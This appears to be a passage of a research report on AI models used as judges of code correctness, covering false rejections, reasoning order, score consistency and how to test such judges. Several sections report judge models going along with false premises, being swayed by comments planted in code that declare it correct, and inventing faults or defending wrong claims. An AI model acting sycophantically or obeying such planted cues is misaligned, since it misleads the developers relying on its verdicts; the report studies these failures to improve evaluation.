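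The judge rejected some correct modules because it invented requirements, for example about timing or how a circuit should reset. It rejected others because it misapplied the rules of Verilog. One correct module shifts a 4-bit number left and stores the result in an 8-bit wire. Gemini 3.8 Flash was 98% confident that the shift would cut off the upper bits, but Verilog does this shift at the wire's 8-bit width, so nothing is lost.

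As in the Python benchmarks, wrong labels had distorted the results. Mahmud found six pairs in which the "buggy" module was logically correct and failed only because of how the simulator handles timing or start-up. These pairs accounted for half of all apparent false acceptances before Mahmud removed them. The one module labeled correct that all twelve models rejected actually contradicted its specification.

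Mahmud also compared real bugs with artificial ones, made by changing a single operator or value, on the same 42 designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones. Many of the bugs in Farrag's Python and Java programs are also artificial, so the false-acceptance rate of about 1% may understate the rate for real bugs.

The rationale-first prompt that helped three of these models changed both the order of reason and verdict and the instruction to trace the circuit. Mahmud separated the effects of these two changes using the same three models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 31B. The table gives averages across the three models.

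| Prompt | Accuracy | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first, short reason | 73.5% | 50.3% | 2.6% |
| Verdict first, step-by-step reason | 72.2% | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Short reason first | 81.4% | 28.1% | 8.8% |
| Step-by-step reason first | 86.7% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

Asking for a detailed analysis after the verdict roughly tripled the length of the answers and did not improve them. Moving even a short reason ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points, and the tracing instruction helped only when the reason came first. Some judges contradicted themselves under the verdict-first prompt. For example, GPT-4.1 mini called one correct module buggy, worked through it, and then wrote that its initial assessment was incorrect. The twelve models made 15 such reversals in total, and they got all 15 cases right when they gave the reason first.

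Part of this improvement comes from judges grading less strictly. When GPT-4.1 mini gave a step-by-step reason first, it rejected 18.4% of correct modules instead of 53.5%, but it accepted 14.0% of buggy ones instead of 2.6%. Its d' rose only from about 1.9 to 2.0, and GPT-4.1's from 1.9 to 2.2. Gemma 4 31B gained much more, from 2.1 to 2.8, because it rejected far fewer correct modules without accepting more buggy ones.

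## Why might reasoning or explaining make a judge stricter?

Reasoning or explaining could make a judge stricter for at least five reasons, but experiments have isolated few of them. A judge that examines a program in more detail has more chances to raise a false alarm. It may invent a requirement, take a request for a fix as a hint that something is wrong, or commit early to a mistaken claim. Sometimes the judge is also right to reject a program that the tests wrongly labeled as correct.

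When a judge gives its verdict before its explanation, the explanation can't affect the verdict, though the request for one can. The table shows where each mechanism could operate. The effects in the second column can still apply to a thinking model that reasons in hidden text before answering, even if the prompt asks for the verdict first.

| Mechanism | Reasoning before the verdict | Explanation after the verdict | Evidence |
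|---|---|---|---|
| More checks, more false alarms | Could change the verdict | Too late to change it | Indirect experiments, with mixed results |
| Invented requirements or failures | Could change the verdict | Too late to change it | What judges wrote |
| A request for a fix implies a fault | Could change the verdict | Could change it, through the prompt | Experiments on the whole request and on other hints |
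| An early wrong claim steers the rest | Could change the verdict | Affects only the explanation | What judges wrote |
| The label is wrong | Makes the judge look too strict | Makes the judge look too strict | Researchers ran the programs |

### More checks, more false alarms

A judge needs only one fault to reject a program, but it has to clear the program on every point to accept it. Suppose it makes n checks on a correct program, and each has a probability p of raising a false alarm. If the checks are independent and the judge rejects the program after any alarm, then

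false-rejection rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a judge runs independent checks on a piece of correct code and rejects it if any check fails. If each check has a 3% chance of failing wrongly, the false-rejection rate rises from 3% with one check to 16.7% with six. These figures are hypothetical and weren't measured on a real judge.

The same model can show when extra checks are worth making. Every check in the table has a 3% chance of a false alarm, but the checks differ in how well they find bugs.

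| Invented judge | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check that catches 80% of bugs | 3.0% | 80.0% | 2.7 |
| The same check plus five that find no bugs | 16.7% | 82.8% | 1.9 |
| One check that catches 30% of bugs | 3.0% | 30.0% | 1.4 |
| Six checks that each catch 30% of bugs | 16.7% | 88.2% | 2.2 |

Adding checks makes both judges stricter, but the first gets worse at telling correct programs from buggy ones and the second gets better. Real checks are unlikely to be independent. A judge that misreads the requirement may fail a program on several checks because of that one mistake, so its false rejections would rise more slowly than the formula predicts. A judge can also use its reasoning to recheck the faults it reports. If it withdrew two of every three false alarms, six checks would give a false-rejection rate of only 5.9%.

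Reasoning might make a judge stricter by giving it more chances to invent a bug. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and rated models' critiques of them. Longer critiques tended to cover more of the problems but were also more likely to include invented bugs and nitpicks. These critics did not have to accept or reject programs, and a reader could ignore one bad comment, but a judge that acts on such a comment rejects the whole program. The tests-first judge in the study by Moon and colleagues also rejected more correct programs, though its tests may have contained errors.

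Other experiments contradict the simple version of the model. Mahmud's judges rejected far fewer correct circuits when they traced the design before the verdict, although tracing involves more checks. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) asked models whether C programs had properties such as freedom from memory errors. Qwen3-32B detected about 78% of violations with thinking on, compared with 57% with thinking off, and in both cases it correctly judged about 95% of the programs without violations.

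With thinking on, the smaller Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 85.4% on programs without violations and from 49.4% to 48.0% on programs with them. Part of the drop may come from answers that ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict, which Bayer and colleagues counted as wrong.

### Invented requirements and failures

A judge may reject a correct program because of a rule or failure that doesn't exist. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the main reason the judge gave.

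| Reason | Share | What the judge claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | The code breaks a rule that the task never states |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | The code is off by one, for instance with < in place of ≤ |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | The code fails a requirement that the judge has misunderstood |
| Other reasons | 12.8% | For example, the code might crash, runs slowly or has poor style |

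Complaints about style, speed and numerical precision were rare, so fussiness about good practice doesn't explain most of the rejections. "Logic error" was the most common reason for all five models, but this very broad category covers general claims that the algorithm is wrong, often without an input on which the program would fail. Jin and Chen suggest that judges may conclude that a particular program contains a boundary mistake because such mistakes are common in real code.

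The classification has several weaknesses. Jin and Chen don't say who or what assigned the categories. The rejections involve at most 295 different programs. Judging by the published error rates, about three-quarters of the rejections came from MBPP, where Farrag later found the worst label problems, so some of the alleged logic errors may be real.

The judges also gave these reasons after their verdicts, so the classification shows how they defended a rejection, which may differ from what caused it. When judges correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanations matched the symptom, such as incorrect output, in 91% to 100% of cases, but matched the type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and benchmark.

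Crupi and colleagues had judges analyze a function step by step in one call, then give a verdict in a second. They read 15 false rejections and 15 false acceptances from each of eight models, the strongest of which was GPT-4-turbo. In 33% of the false rejections, the judge had criticized statements that weren't in the function or missed features that were there. In another 19%, it had misunderstood the code. Less common causes included complaints about efficiency and about code defined elsewhere that the judge couldn't see.

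Because these judges wrote their analysis before the verdict, the invented faults could have caused the rejections. But Crupi and colleagues did not correct a false claim and rerun the verdict, which would have tested this. They did compare prompts, and the differences were small. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the tests, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was as follows:

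| Prompt | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Score, then rationale | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Reasoning, then verdict | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Neither kind of writing lowered agreement, though kappa can't show whether the judge became stricter.

The same study found another sign that judges reject correct code without good reason. Crupi and colleagues took functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both correctly accepted and rewrote them without changing their behavior, for example by renaming a variable. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. Some reversals would be expected by chance, since the researchers had selected functions that both judges had accepted, but the rewrites added no faults that could justify them.

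Invented requirements also appear in more recent systems. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes a judge that checks database queries generated from plain-language questions. The judge wrongly flagged 148 queries, and in 58% of these cases it cited a constraint that didn't exist. That percentage comes from sorting the cases by keyword, and a second model that repeated the sorting agreed with the original labels only moderately better than chance (kappa of 0.29). Two upgraded judges corrected over 94% of the most common type of false flag, so better models may avoid many of these errors.

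### A request for a fix as a hint

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe or want. A prompt that asks for a fix may suggest that the user expects a fault, and a sycophantic judge would then be more likely to report one. This could happen whether the judge reasons before the verdict or explains it afterward.

The experiments by Jin and Chen and by Farrag tested the whole request and didn't isolate the effect of hinting that something needs fixing. That hint can't explain the part of the rise that came from asking only for an explanation, because that request applied equally to correct and buggy programs.

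*Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tests hints more directly. It examines how two models detect code smells, which are signs of poor design rather than bugs. Changing only the prompt's wording flipped 40% to 72% of their decisions. When the prompt stated a false premise, such as that the code had already passed an automated check, the models usually accepted it. For some smells, they stopped detecting any cases.

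Moon and colleagues put hints in the code itself. Comments that declared the program correct raised acceptance more than any other favorable cue. Cues that undermined the author's authority had a negative effect in 95% of cases, with an average shift of 5.6 percentage points. The hints affected the verdicts even though the judges wrote a rationale first.

Hints can make a judge stricter or more lenient. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) found that models became more lenient when their context included earlier auditing and repair, though it studied step-by-step solutions to problems rather than code. A request to repair something may have the opposite effect.

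A hint that makes a judge more suspicious can also be useful. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) points out that in security reviews, telling a model that code comes from a first-time contributor might help it find more vulnerabilities. The hint might also lead the model to flag more safe code.

A cleaner test of the fix request would reverse it by asking for a justification only if the judge answers YES. If the hint matters, judges should then become more lenient. Neither Jin and Chen nor Farrag tried this.

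### An early claim that steers the rest

A judge model generates each part of its answer from the text before it, including its own claims, so writing a wrong claim can make it more likely to write further support for that claim. This may be why a judge in the CodeJudge experiments defended the false conclusion it had opened with.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, report similar cases. In their setup, one model writes a program, a critic agrees or disagrees that it is correct, and a weaker model judges it. In one case, the critic traced a correct program but left out the step that lowers a counter after each round, so it concluded that the program would return −1 instead of 3. The model that wrote the program pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated its faulty trace.

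In another case, the author and the critic agreed that a program was correct, and it passed all ten tests. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, rejected it because of the second of these lines:

```
if prev_node != -1:
    R[prev_node] = next_node
```

The judge wrote that `prev_node` could be −1 here, which in Python would overwrite the last item in the list, but the first line rules this out. The judge then gave two different traces of the same example, both wrong.

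Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' reasoning. Opus found that the judge had built up an argument for the wrong verdict in 67% to 100% of false rejections, depending on the models and format. On code, it more often traced false acceptances to shortcuts, such as repeating the author's claims without checking them. No human checked these labels.

These cases don't prove that the early claim caused the verdict, because a judge already likely to reject a program might produce the same text. A researcher could test this by inserting or removing a claim partway through the judge's reasoning and letting the judge continue, but Elasky and colleagues did not.

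Judges also don't always stick to their first claim. Some of Mahmud's judges reversed their verdicts while explaining them. In Jin and Chen's study, GPT-4o contradicted its own verdict 61 times in nearly 3,000 responses, and in 93% of those cases it rejected a program and then described it favorably. Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself 147 times, but in 88% of those cases it accepted a program and then claimed it had a fault. An early claim can also favor the program, and sticking to it would then make the judge more lenient.

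### Objections that are right

Some apparent strictness disappears when researchers correct the labels, as it did in Farrag's audit. Wrong labels can also distort a comparison between prompts, because a judge that reasons better will find more of the real bugs that the tests missed and be marked wrong for rejecting that code.

Crupi and colleagues checked their tests before they started. For 9 of 230 Java problems, a function with an empty body passed, and for another 17, a function that just returned a fixed value such as zero passed. They removed these problems, but a few of the rejections they later read, which had been counted as false, were still correct objections to faulty code.

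Elasky and colleagues used models to audit BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python tasks, and flagged problems in 57% of them. The audit recorded 243 cases of tests too weak to catch a bad program and 358 cases of faulty tests. In one task, the test required three files in the same folder to share a name, which is impossible. A judge that rejects a bad program can look too strict if the tests are too weak to catch it, and a judge that accepts a good program looks too lenient if a faulty test fails it.

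Some objections are neither right nor wrong. The BigCodeBench audit also recorded 552 cases of ambiguous requirements, where two reasonable readers could disagree about what the program should do. The study of audit-repair context had a separate category, "defensible", for false alarms where a stricter reader could have flagged the same step.

### When judges that reason are too lenient

Bayer and colleagues tested 14 models on 500 tasks, with a prompt that told them to go through the code carefully, step by step, before giving a verdict. Most of the models were too lenient. In one full run, they missed 1,069 violations and raised 148 false alarms. Half of the tasks involved a violation, so the mix of programs can't explain the difference.

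The imbalance varied widely between models:

| Model | Correct when there was no violation | Correct when there was a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.9% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.4% | 56.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 97.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 97.5% | 38.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 classified the missed violations. In 44%, the judge model hadn't considered the input or sequence of events that would trigger the fault. In 27%, it had found the fault but dismissed it. For example, one program cleared 41 bytes of a 40-byte structure. Devstral 2 noticed the extra byte but called it acceptable because it was unlikely to cause a crash. The task was to decide whether every memory access stayed within bounds, so the correct answer was no.

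The task may explain why these models were too lenient while Jin and Chen's judges were too strict. Bayer and colleagues asked about one property at a time and told the models to ignore any other problems, which left fewer grounds for a mistaken objection. The violations were also harder to find in longer programs. Qwen3-32B caught 90.0% of them in programs of up to 25 lines but only 32.1% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Bayer and colleagues did not test a prompt that asked for only a verdict, so their results don't show that reasoning caused the leniency.

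Elasky and colleagues give an example in which a judge invented something in the program's favor. The program contained these lines:

```
m = 1
while m < n: m <<= 1
print(4 * m)
```

When n is 0, the correct answer is 1, but the program prints 4. The critic correctly flagged this input as a failure but got the printed value wrong. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, then wrote a table of checks in which the program treated n = 0 as a special case and printed 1, although the program has no such case. The judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

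Judges in this study were often lenient. In the reported results, Qwen3.5-35B accepted nearly two-thirds of incorrect programs and rejected about 6% of correct ones when it judged without a critic. After seeing the critic's first message, it accepted about 30% of incorrect programs and rejected about 5% of correct ones. More objections did not increase false rejections, probably because the critic recognized faults better than the judge did. The critic did not help gpt-oss-20B, which often repeated the critic's claims without checking them.

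Elasky and colleagues also experimented with the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to trace an example itself, treat the author's defense as biased, reject a program only if it could show an input that fails, and lean toward acceptance when in doubt. The researchers suspected that these four instructions were encouraging the judge to invent counterexamples, so they removed them. The table shows the effect on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect programs, when each judge worked without a critic.

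| Judge | Original prompt | Without the four instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The instructions hurt one judge, made little difference to another and helped the third. Part of gpt-oss-20B's drop without the instructions may be due to formatting, since it also produced more malformed verdicts. The experiment also can't show which instruction mattered. The first two could make a judge more suspicious and the last two more lenient, and macro-F1 doesn't separate false rejections from false acceptances.

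## Does reasoning make a judge's scores less consistent or less informative?

Reasoning before a score tends to make the score less informative, because it hides how unsure the judge was. Its effect on consistency is mixed. Judges that compare two answers usually contradict themselves less when they reason first, but a code judge that worked through many steps gave less repeatable scores than one that answered in a single call.

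Several different problems can look like unreliable scoring. A judge reviewing the repaired gcd function might accept it on one run and reject it on the next. It might give the function a higher score than another program when it scores each separately, but prefer the other program when it sees both together. It might answer NO and then explain why the code is correct. Or it might answer YES without reporting that it gave YES a probability of only 55%. The last problem is a loss of information, and the first three are inconsistencies. A judge can have any one of these problems without the others.

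### How reasoning hides a judge's doubt

A judge asked for a score from 1 to 9 computes a probability for each possible score before it writes one. Most systems keep only the score it writes, usually the most likely one. A developer with access to the probabilities can instead calculate the mean score by multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared these probabilities with and without a short explanation before the score. When GPT-4o graded one response at a time on RewardBench, the standard deviation averaged about 0.8 points on the 1–9 scale without the explanation and 0.3 points with it (0.103 and 0.039 as fractions of the scale's range). The probabilities were more concentrated with reasoning in all 12 comparisons the paper reports for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B.

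An invented example with similar spreads shows why this matters. A judge scores two programs, and B is the better one.

| | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A, no reasoning | 35% | 40% | 25% | 7 | 6.90 |
| Program B, no reasoning | 20% | 45% | 35% | 7 | 7.15 |
| Program A, after reasoning | 5% | 90% | 5% | 7 | 7.00 |
| Program B, after reasoning | 4% | 90% | 6% | 7 | 7.02 |

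The most likely score is 7 in every row, so it can't distinguish the programs. Without reasoning, B's mean score is a quarter of a point higher than A's. After reasoning, the gap is only 0.02 points, so the mean gives almost no more information than the most likely score.

Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute the narrowing to the judge committing itself to one line of reasoning. Imagine a judge that could reason about a program in two ways. Half the time it concludes that the program handles empty input and scores it about 8, and half the time it concludes that the program crashes and scores it about 4. Either way, it looks confident by the time it writes the score. The full uncertainty has two parts:

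total variance = average variance after one line of reasoning + variance between the mean scores of different lines

If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points after each line of reasoning, the variance within a line is 0.09, compared with 4 between lines. A single run reveals only the 0.09, about 2% of the total. The rest appears only if the judge runs several times and sometimes reasons differently. These differences can both hide uncertainty in a single run and make scores vary between runs. Wang, Zhang and Choi always had the judge write the most likely next token, so they saw only one line of reasoning per response.

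### What the lost information costs

The same study measured how often each judge favoured the response that people had labelled better. With the mean score, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of the 40 comparisons where they scored responses, either one at a time or two together. Reasoning usually helped when judges named the better of two responses without scoring them. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, using the probabilities in both formats.

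| Judge | Scoring one response: with reasoning | Without | Naming the better of two: with reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

For the three small models, whether reasoning helped depended on the format. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that these models gained more from reasoning than they lost in information when comparing two responses, because that task is harder. GPT-4o did slightly better without reasoning in both formats.

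When a judge scores one response at a time, most of the accuracy lost to reasoning affects only systems that use the score probabilities. Removing the explanation raised the four judges' accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when the mean score was used, but by only 1.4 points when the most likely score was used. Without reasoning, GPT-4o gave both responses the same most likely score on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean score was right on 72% of those ties. With reasoning, it tied on 13% of pairs and the mean score was right on 64% of them, so the probabilities still held some information after reasoning, but less.

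These results come from older models and mostly from general chat. The prompts covered helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy. The closest match to code judging is RewardBench's Reasoning subset. Its 1,431 pairs come from a maths collection and from HumanEvalPack, which is also the source of Jin and Chen's HumanEval pairs. HumanEvalPack has 164 tasks in each of six programming languages. If RewardBench uses each task once per language, 984 of the pairs, or 69%, are code.

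On that subset, all four judges scored more accurately without reasoning when using the mean. For single responses, the gain was only 1 point for GPT-4o but 11.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. This seems to conflict with Jayarao and colleagues' finding that thinking raised a small Qwen3 model's accuracy in the same category by 19 points. But Qwen3 had been trained to reason at length, whereas Wang, Zhang and Choi asked models without such training for a short explanation. Writing a few sentences may commit a judge to a conclusion before it has checked it. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested only one reasoning prompt per format, so their results can't show whether a longer analysis would have done better.

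Reasoning also made the effect of presentation order more extreme. When GPT-4o chose the better of two responses, swapping their order shifted its preference by about the same average amount with reasoning (0.086) as without (0.087), where 1 is a complete reversal. But the average squared shift was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without. With reasoning, the average shift and the average squared shift were nearly equal, which is possible only if almost every shift was close to 0 or 1. GPT-4o therefore mostly either kept its preference or reversed it completely. Without reasoning, more of the shifts were partial, so a developer could have seen that the judge was unsure.

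### Contradictory verdicts on pairs

Removing reasoning usually made judges less consistent in Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* Their test, SAGE, needs no correct answers. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. SAGE then measures two things:

- **Instability within pairs** is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts disagree. It combines the effect of order with random variation, because the judge sees each order once.
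- **Violations of a consistent ranking** are the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change before all of them fit one ranking. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has at least one violation.

In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so the answers are much closer in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of 13 judges, but its verdicts were still inconsistent on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones.

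The standard prompt asked the judges for a detailed explanation before the verdict. When Feng and colleagues told them to give only the verdict, most became less consistent on both versions. On the hard version, Qwen3-30B became 52% less stable, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. In a separate test, gpt-oss-120b became slightly more consistent as its reasoning setting rose from low to high.

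But more text does not always help. Feng and colleagues also had several copies of Qwen3-4B debate each pair in roles such as critic and scientist. Instability rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on easy pairs and from 38.6% to 65.1% on hard ones. Having the judge write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair reduced instability by 16.1%. This suggests that some judges are inconsistent because their standards change from pair to pair, and that reasoning helps most when it keeps those standards fixed.

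SAGE also compares scoring answers individually with comparing them directly. The judge scores each answer twice, and Feng and colleagues check whether the answer with the higher average also wins the direct comparison. For GPT-5-Chat, the two formats agreed on 77.7% of easy pairs but only 41.5% of hard ones. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 53.1% and 20.2%. Tied scores probably explain part of the disagreement, since two answers of similar quality often receive the same score. Without reasoning, the formats generally agreed less on easy pairs. On hard pairs, agreement often fell for the weaker judges but stayed the same or rose slightly for a few strong ones.

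The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. SAGE uses written verdicts about pairs, and reasoning also helped the small models in Wang, Zhang and Choi's study in that setting. Reasoning most harmed single-response scores read from probabilities, which SAGE does not measure. In both studies, at least one of the stronger models gained little from written reasoning.

SAGE is limited as evidence about code because its categories include maths, factual accuracy and instruction-following, but not programming. It also measures consistency rather than correctness, so a judge that always preferred the longer answer would get a perfect score. Across the 13 judges, the more consistent ones did tend to make fewer errors (instability and error rate had a rank correlation of 0.89 on RewardBench 2). But this doesn't show that a prompt which makes one judge more consistent also makes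 it more accurate.

### Scores for code

The nearest evidence for code comes from AXIOM, a method for building graded sets of programs that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*. Their benchmark has 1,962 programs in Python, Java and C++, each with a score for how much work it needs before release:

- 5: none
- 4: the program works but needs minor tidying
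- 3: the program works but needs restructuring
- 2: a small repair would make the program work
- 1: the program needs major repairs
- 0: rewriting it would be easier

Language models made most of the lower-scoring programs by damaging good ones according to set rules. For example, one program should remove everything except digits from phone numbers. The damaged version converts the text to a number before removing the punctuation, so it fails its tests. A small change would fix it, and it scores 2. Tests checked whether each program worked, and a programmer then reviewed the scores.

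Wang and colleagues compared three judging methods, each involving more work than the last. ICE-Score calls the model once. CodeJudge calls it twice, and in this comparison the second call gives a score. CodeVisionary has an agent that can use tools and run code, and then several judge models discuss the program. The table covers the 1,632 programs with true scores from 1 to 5. Ranking is Spearman's ρ, which measures how well the judge puts programs in the right order. Agreement is Krippendorff's α, which also measures how closely the scores themselves match. For both, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

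| Judge model | Method | Ranking | Agreement | Mean score (true mean 2.944) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | ICE-Score | 0.40 | 0.32 | 2.358 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | CodeJudge | 0.34 | 0.05 | 1.710 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | CodeVisionary | 0.49 | 0.20 | 1.577 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ICE-Score | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1.812 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CodeJudge | 0.33 | −0.09 | 1.388 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CodeVisionary | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.738 |

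CodeVisionary ranked programs better than ICE-Score with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With both models, its scores agreed less with the true scores than ICE-Score's did. Ranking can improve while agreement falls if a judge becomes stricter. For example, a judge that gives 3, 2 and 1 to programs that deserve 5, 4 and 3 puts them in the right order, but each score is two points too low.

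All six combinations scored programs too low on average. ICE-Score with DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest, at 0.59 points below the true mean. Every program with a true score of 3 or more works, so a team that accepted only programs the judge scored 3 or higher would risk rejecting working code. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training models to be helpful makes them more likely to point out defects.

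CodeVisionary recognised working code better than ICE-Score did, despite its lower agreement. Wang and colleagues checked whether each judge placed programs on the right side of the line between scores of 2 and 3, using a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect verdicts. ICE-Score reached 0.35 to 0.40, and CodeVisionary's correlation was 17% higher with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 21% higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash. CodeVisionary could run the programs, so its advantage may come from seeing the results rather than from longer reasoning. All the judges graded code quality poorly, which lowers their agreement with the true scores because quality determines whether a program gets a 3, 4 or 5.

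The agent also did worse on some easy cases. The benchmark's 0-point programs answer a different task, which a judge should recognise at once. When Wang and colleagues included them, DeepSeek-V3.1's ranking score fell from 0.65 with ICE-Score to 0.61 with CodeVisionary. They suspect DeepSeek's long reasoning led it to find merit in useless code. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tends to reason more briefly, improved from 0.60 to 0.63.

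To measure repeatability, Wang and colleagues ran each method five times with Gemini 2.5 Flash on one part of the benchmark. The table shows how closely the five scores for each program agreed and how much the ranking result for the whole set varied between runs.

| Method | Agreement between runs (α) | Standard deviation of the ranking result |
|---|---|---|
| ICE-Score | 0.87 | 0.024 |
| CodeJudge | 0.74 | 0.014 |
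| CodeVisionary | 0.52 | 0.017 |

The methods with more steps gave less repeatable scores to individual programs. Small differences can add up across steps. If each of 20 steps went the same way on 98% of reruns, the whole sequence would repeat only 67% of the time, although different sequences can still lead to the same score. The ranking result for the whole set barely changed, because the variations on different programs largely cancelled out. This instability therefore matters less to a researcher comparing judges than to a developer acting on the verdict for a single program.

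The experiment shows that elaborate judging can be less repeatable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the three methods differ in their prompts and tools as well as in how much the model writes.

### Yes-or-no verdicts on a second run

Yes-or-no verdicts on code can be far more stable than CodeVisionary's scores. In Farrag's replication, 88 of 3,341 repeated verdicts changed (2.6%). Rejections of correct programs were much less stable. Of the 167 that had a second answer, 28 became acceptances (16.8%).

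If those 167 requests are among the 3,341, they make up 5% of the repeats but 32% of the changed verdicts. This would be expected if many false rejections were close calls, because a judge changes its verdict more often when its confidence is near the threshold than when it is 99%. Still, the judge repeated 139 of the 167 rejections on the second run, so most of these errors were not random.

Farrag does not separate the repeats by prompt, so the figures don't show whether asking for an explanation, which made the judges stricter, also made them less stable. A fair test would run each prompt several times on the same programs and compare how often each prompt's verdicts change.

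A judge can also fail to return a verdict. Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason about two answers and then choose one in a set format. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a model specialised in code, gave a verdict in that format about 99% of the time. A general-purpose Qwen model did so only about 44% of the time and often kept writing until it reached its length limit. Leaving out responses without a valid verdict can make a judge that reasons at length look more reliable than it is in use.

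### Verdicts that contradict their explanations

To find the contradictions mentioned earlier, Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation under the Direct+Explain and Full prompts supported its verdict, regardless of whether the verdict was right. The rates below are estimates, calculated by dividing the number of reported contradictions by 2,948, which is twice the number of programs because there were two prompts.

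| Judge | Contradictions | Share of responses | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 2.1% | NO, then a favourable explanation (93%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 3.3% | YES, then a claimed fault (73%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 5.0% | YES, then a claimed fault (88%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | 5.4% | YES, then a claimed fault (72%) |

The true rates may be higher, because the Full prompt doesn't ask for an explanation after a YES, and a response without one can't contradict itself. GPT-4o also graded its own explanations, and Jin and Chen don't report that a human checked its labels.

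Also asking the judge for a fix had no consistent effect on the number of contradictory or unclear explanations. From Direct+Explain to Full, the number rose from 24 to 39 for GPT-4o but fell from 185 to 128 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Contradictions between GPT-4o's verdicts and its explanations account for few of its errors. Its published error rates imply about 1,100 false rejections under the two prompts. Even if the program was correct every time GPT-4o answered NO and then gave a favourable explanation, those cases would make up only about 57 of the false rejections, or 5%. In nearly all the rest, the explanation supported the mistaken verdict, so a developer could not have caught the error by looking for contradictions.

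## How should a code judge be set up and tested?

Teams should test a judge on their own kind of code, with every prompt they might use, and choose a prompt based on how they will use the verdict. Running the program can also help the judge, but how much it helps depends on the quality of the tests and on what the judge runs.

### Six conditions for one judge

Earlier studies ran only parts of the test that would show whether a particular judge should reason before grading. Farrag's judges could think under every prompt, and Jin and Chen tried their analysis-first prompts only on correct programs. In the full test, one judge grades the same correct and buggy programs under six conditions.

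| Prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | No reasoning | Hidden reasoning |
| Verdict-first | Explanation after the verdict | Hidden reasoning, then an explanation after the verdict |
| Rationale-first | Written analysis | Hidden reasoning and written analysis |

With thinking off, comparing the rationale-first and verdict-only prompts shows the effect of written analysis. Comparing the verdict-first and verdict-only prompts shows the effect of requesting an explanation. Turning thinking on under the verdict-only prompt shows the effect of hidden reasoning. Some models can't turn thinking off, so they can be tested only in the thinking-on conditions in the right-hand column.

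All other wording should stay the same. Zhao and colleagues found that small cues about authority, sentiment or length shifted code judges' choices. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models check AI agents' work against lists of requirements. The weaker judges were more sensitive to the prompt.

A tester could adapt the prompts from *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), a study of question answering. Its direct prompt asks for a single Yes or No. Its reasoning version asks the judge to think step by step, for up to 256 tokens, and then asks for the same Yes or No in a second message. A code judge would probably need more than 256 tokens, because if it ran out halfway through tracing the code, it would have to decide on an incomplete analysis.

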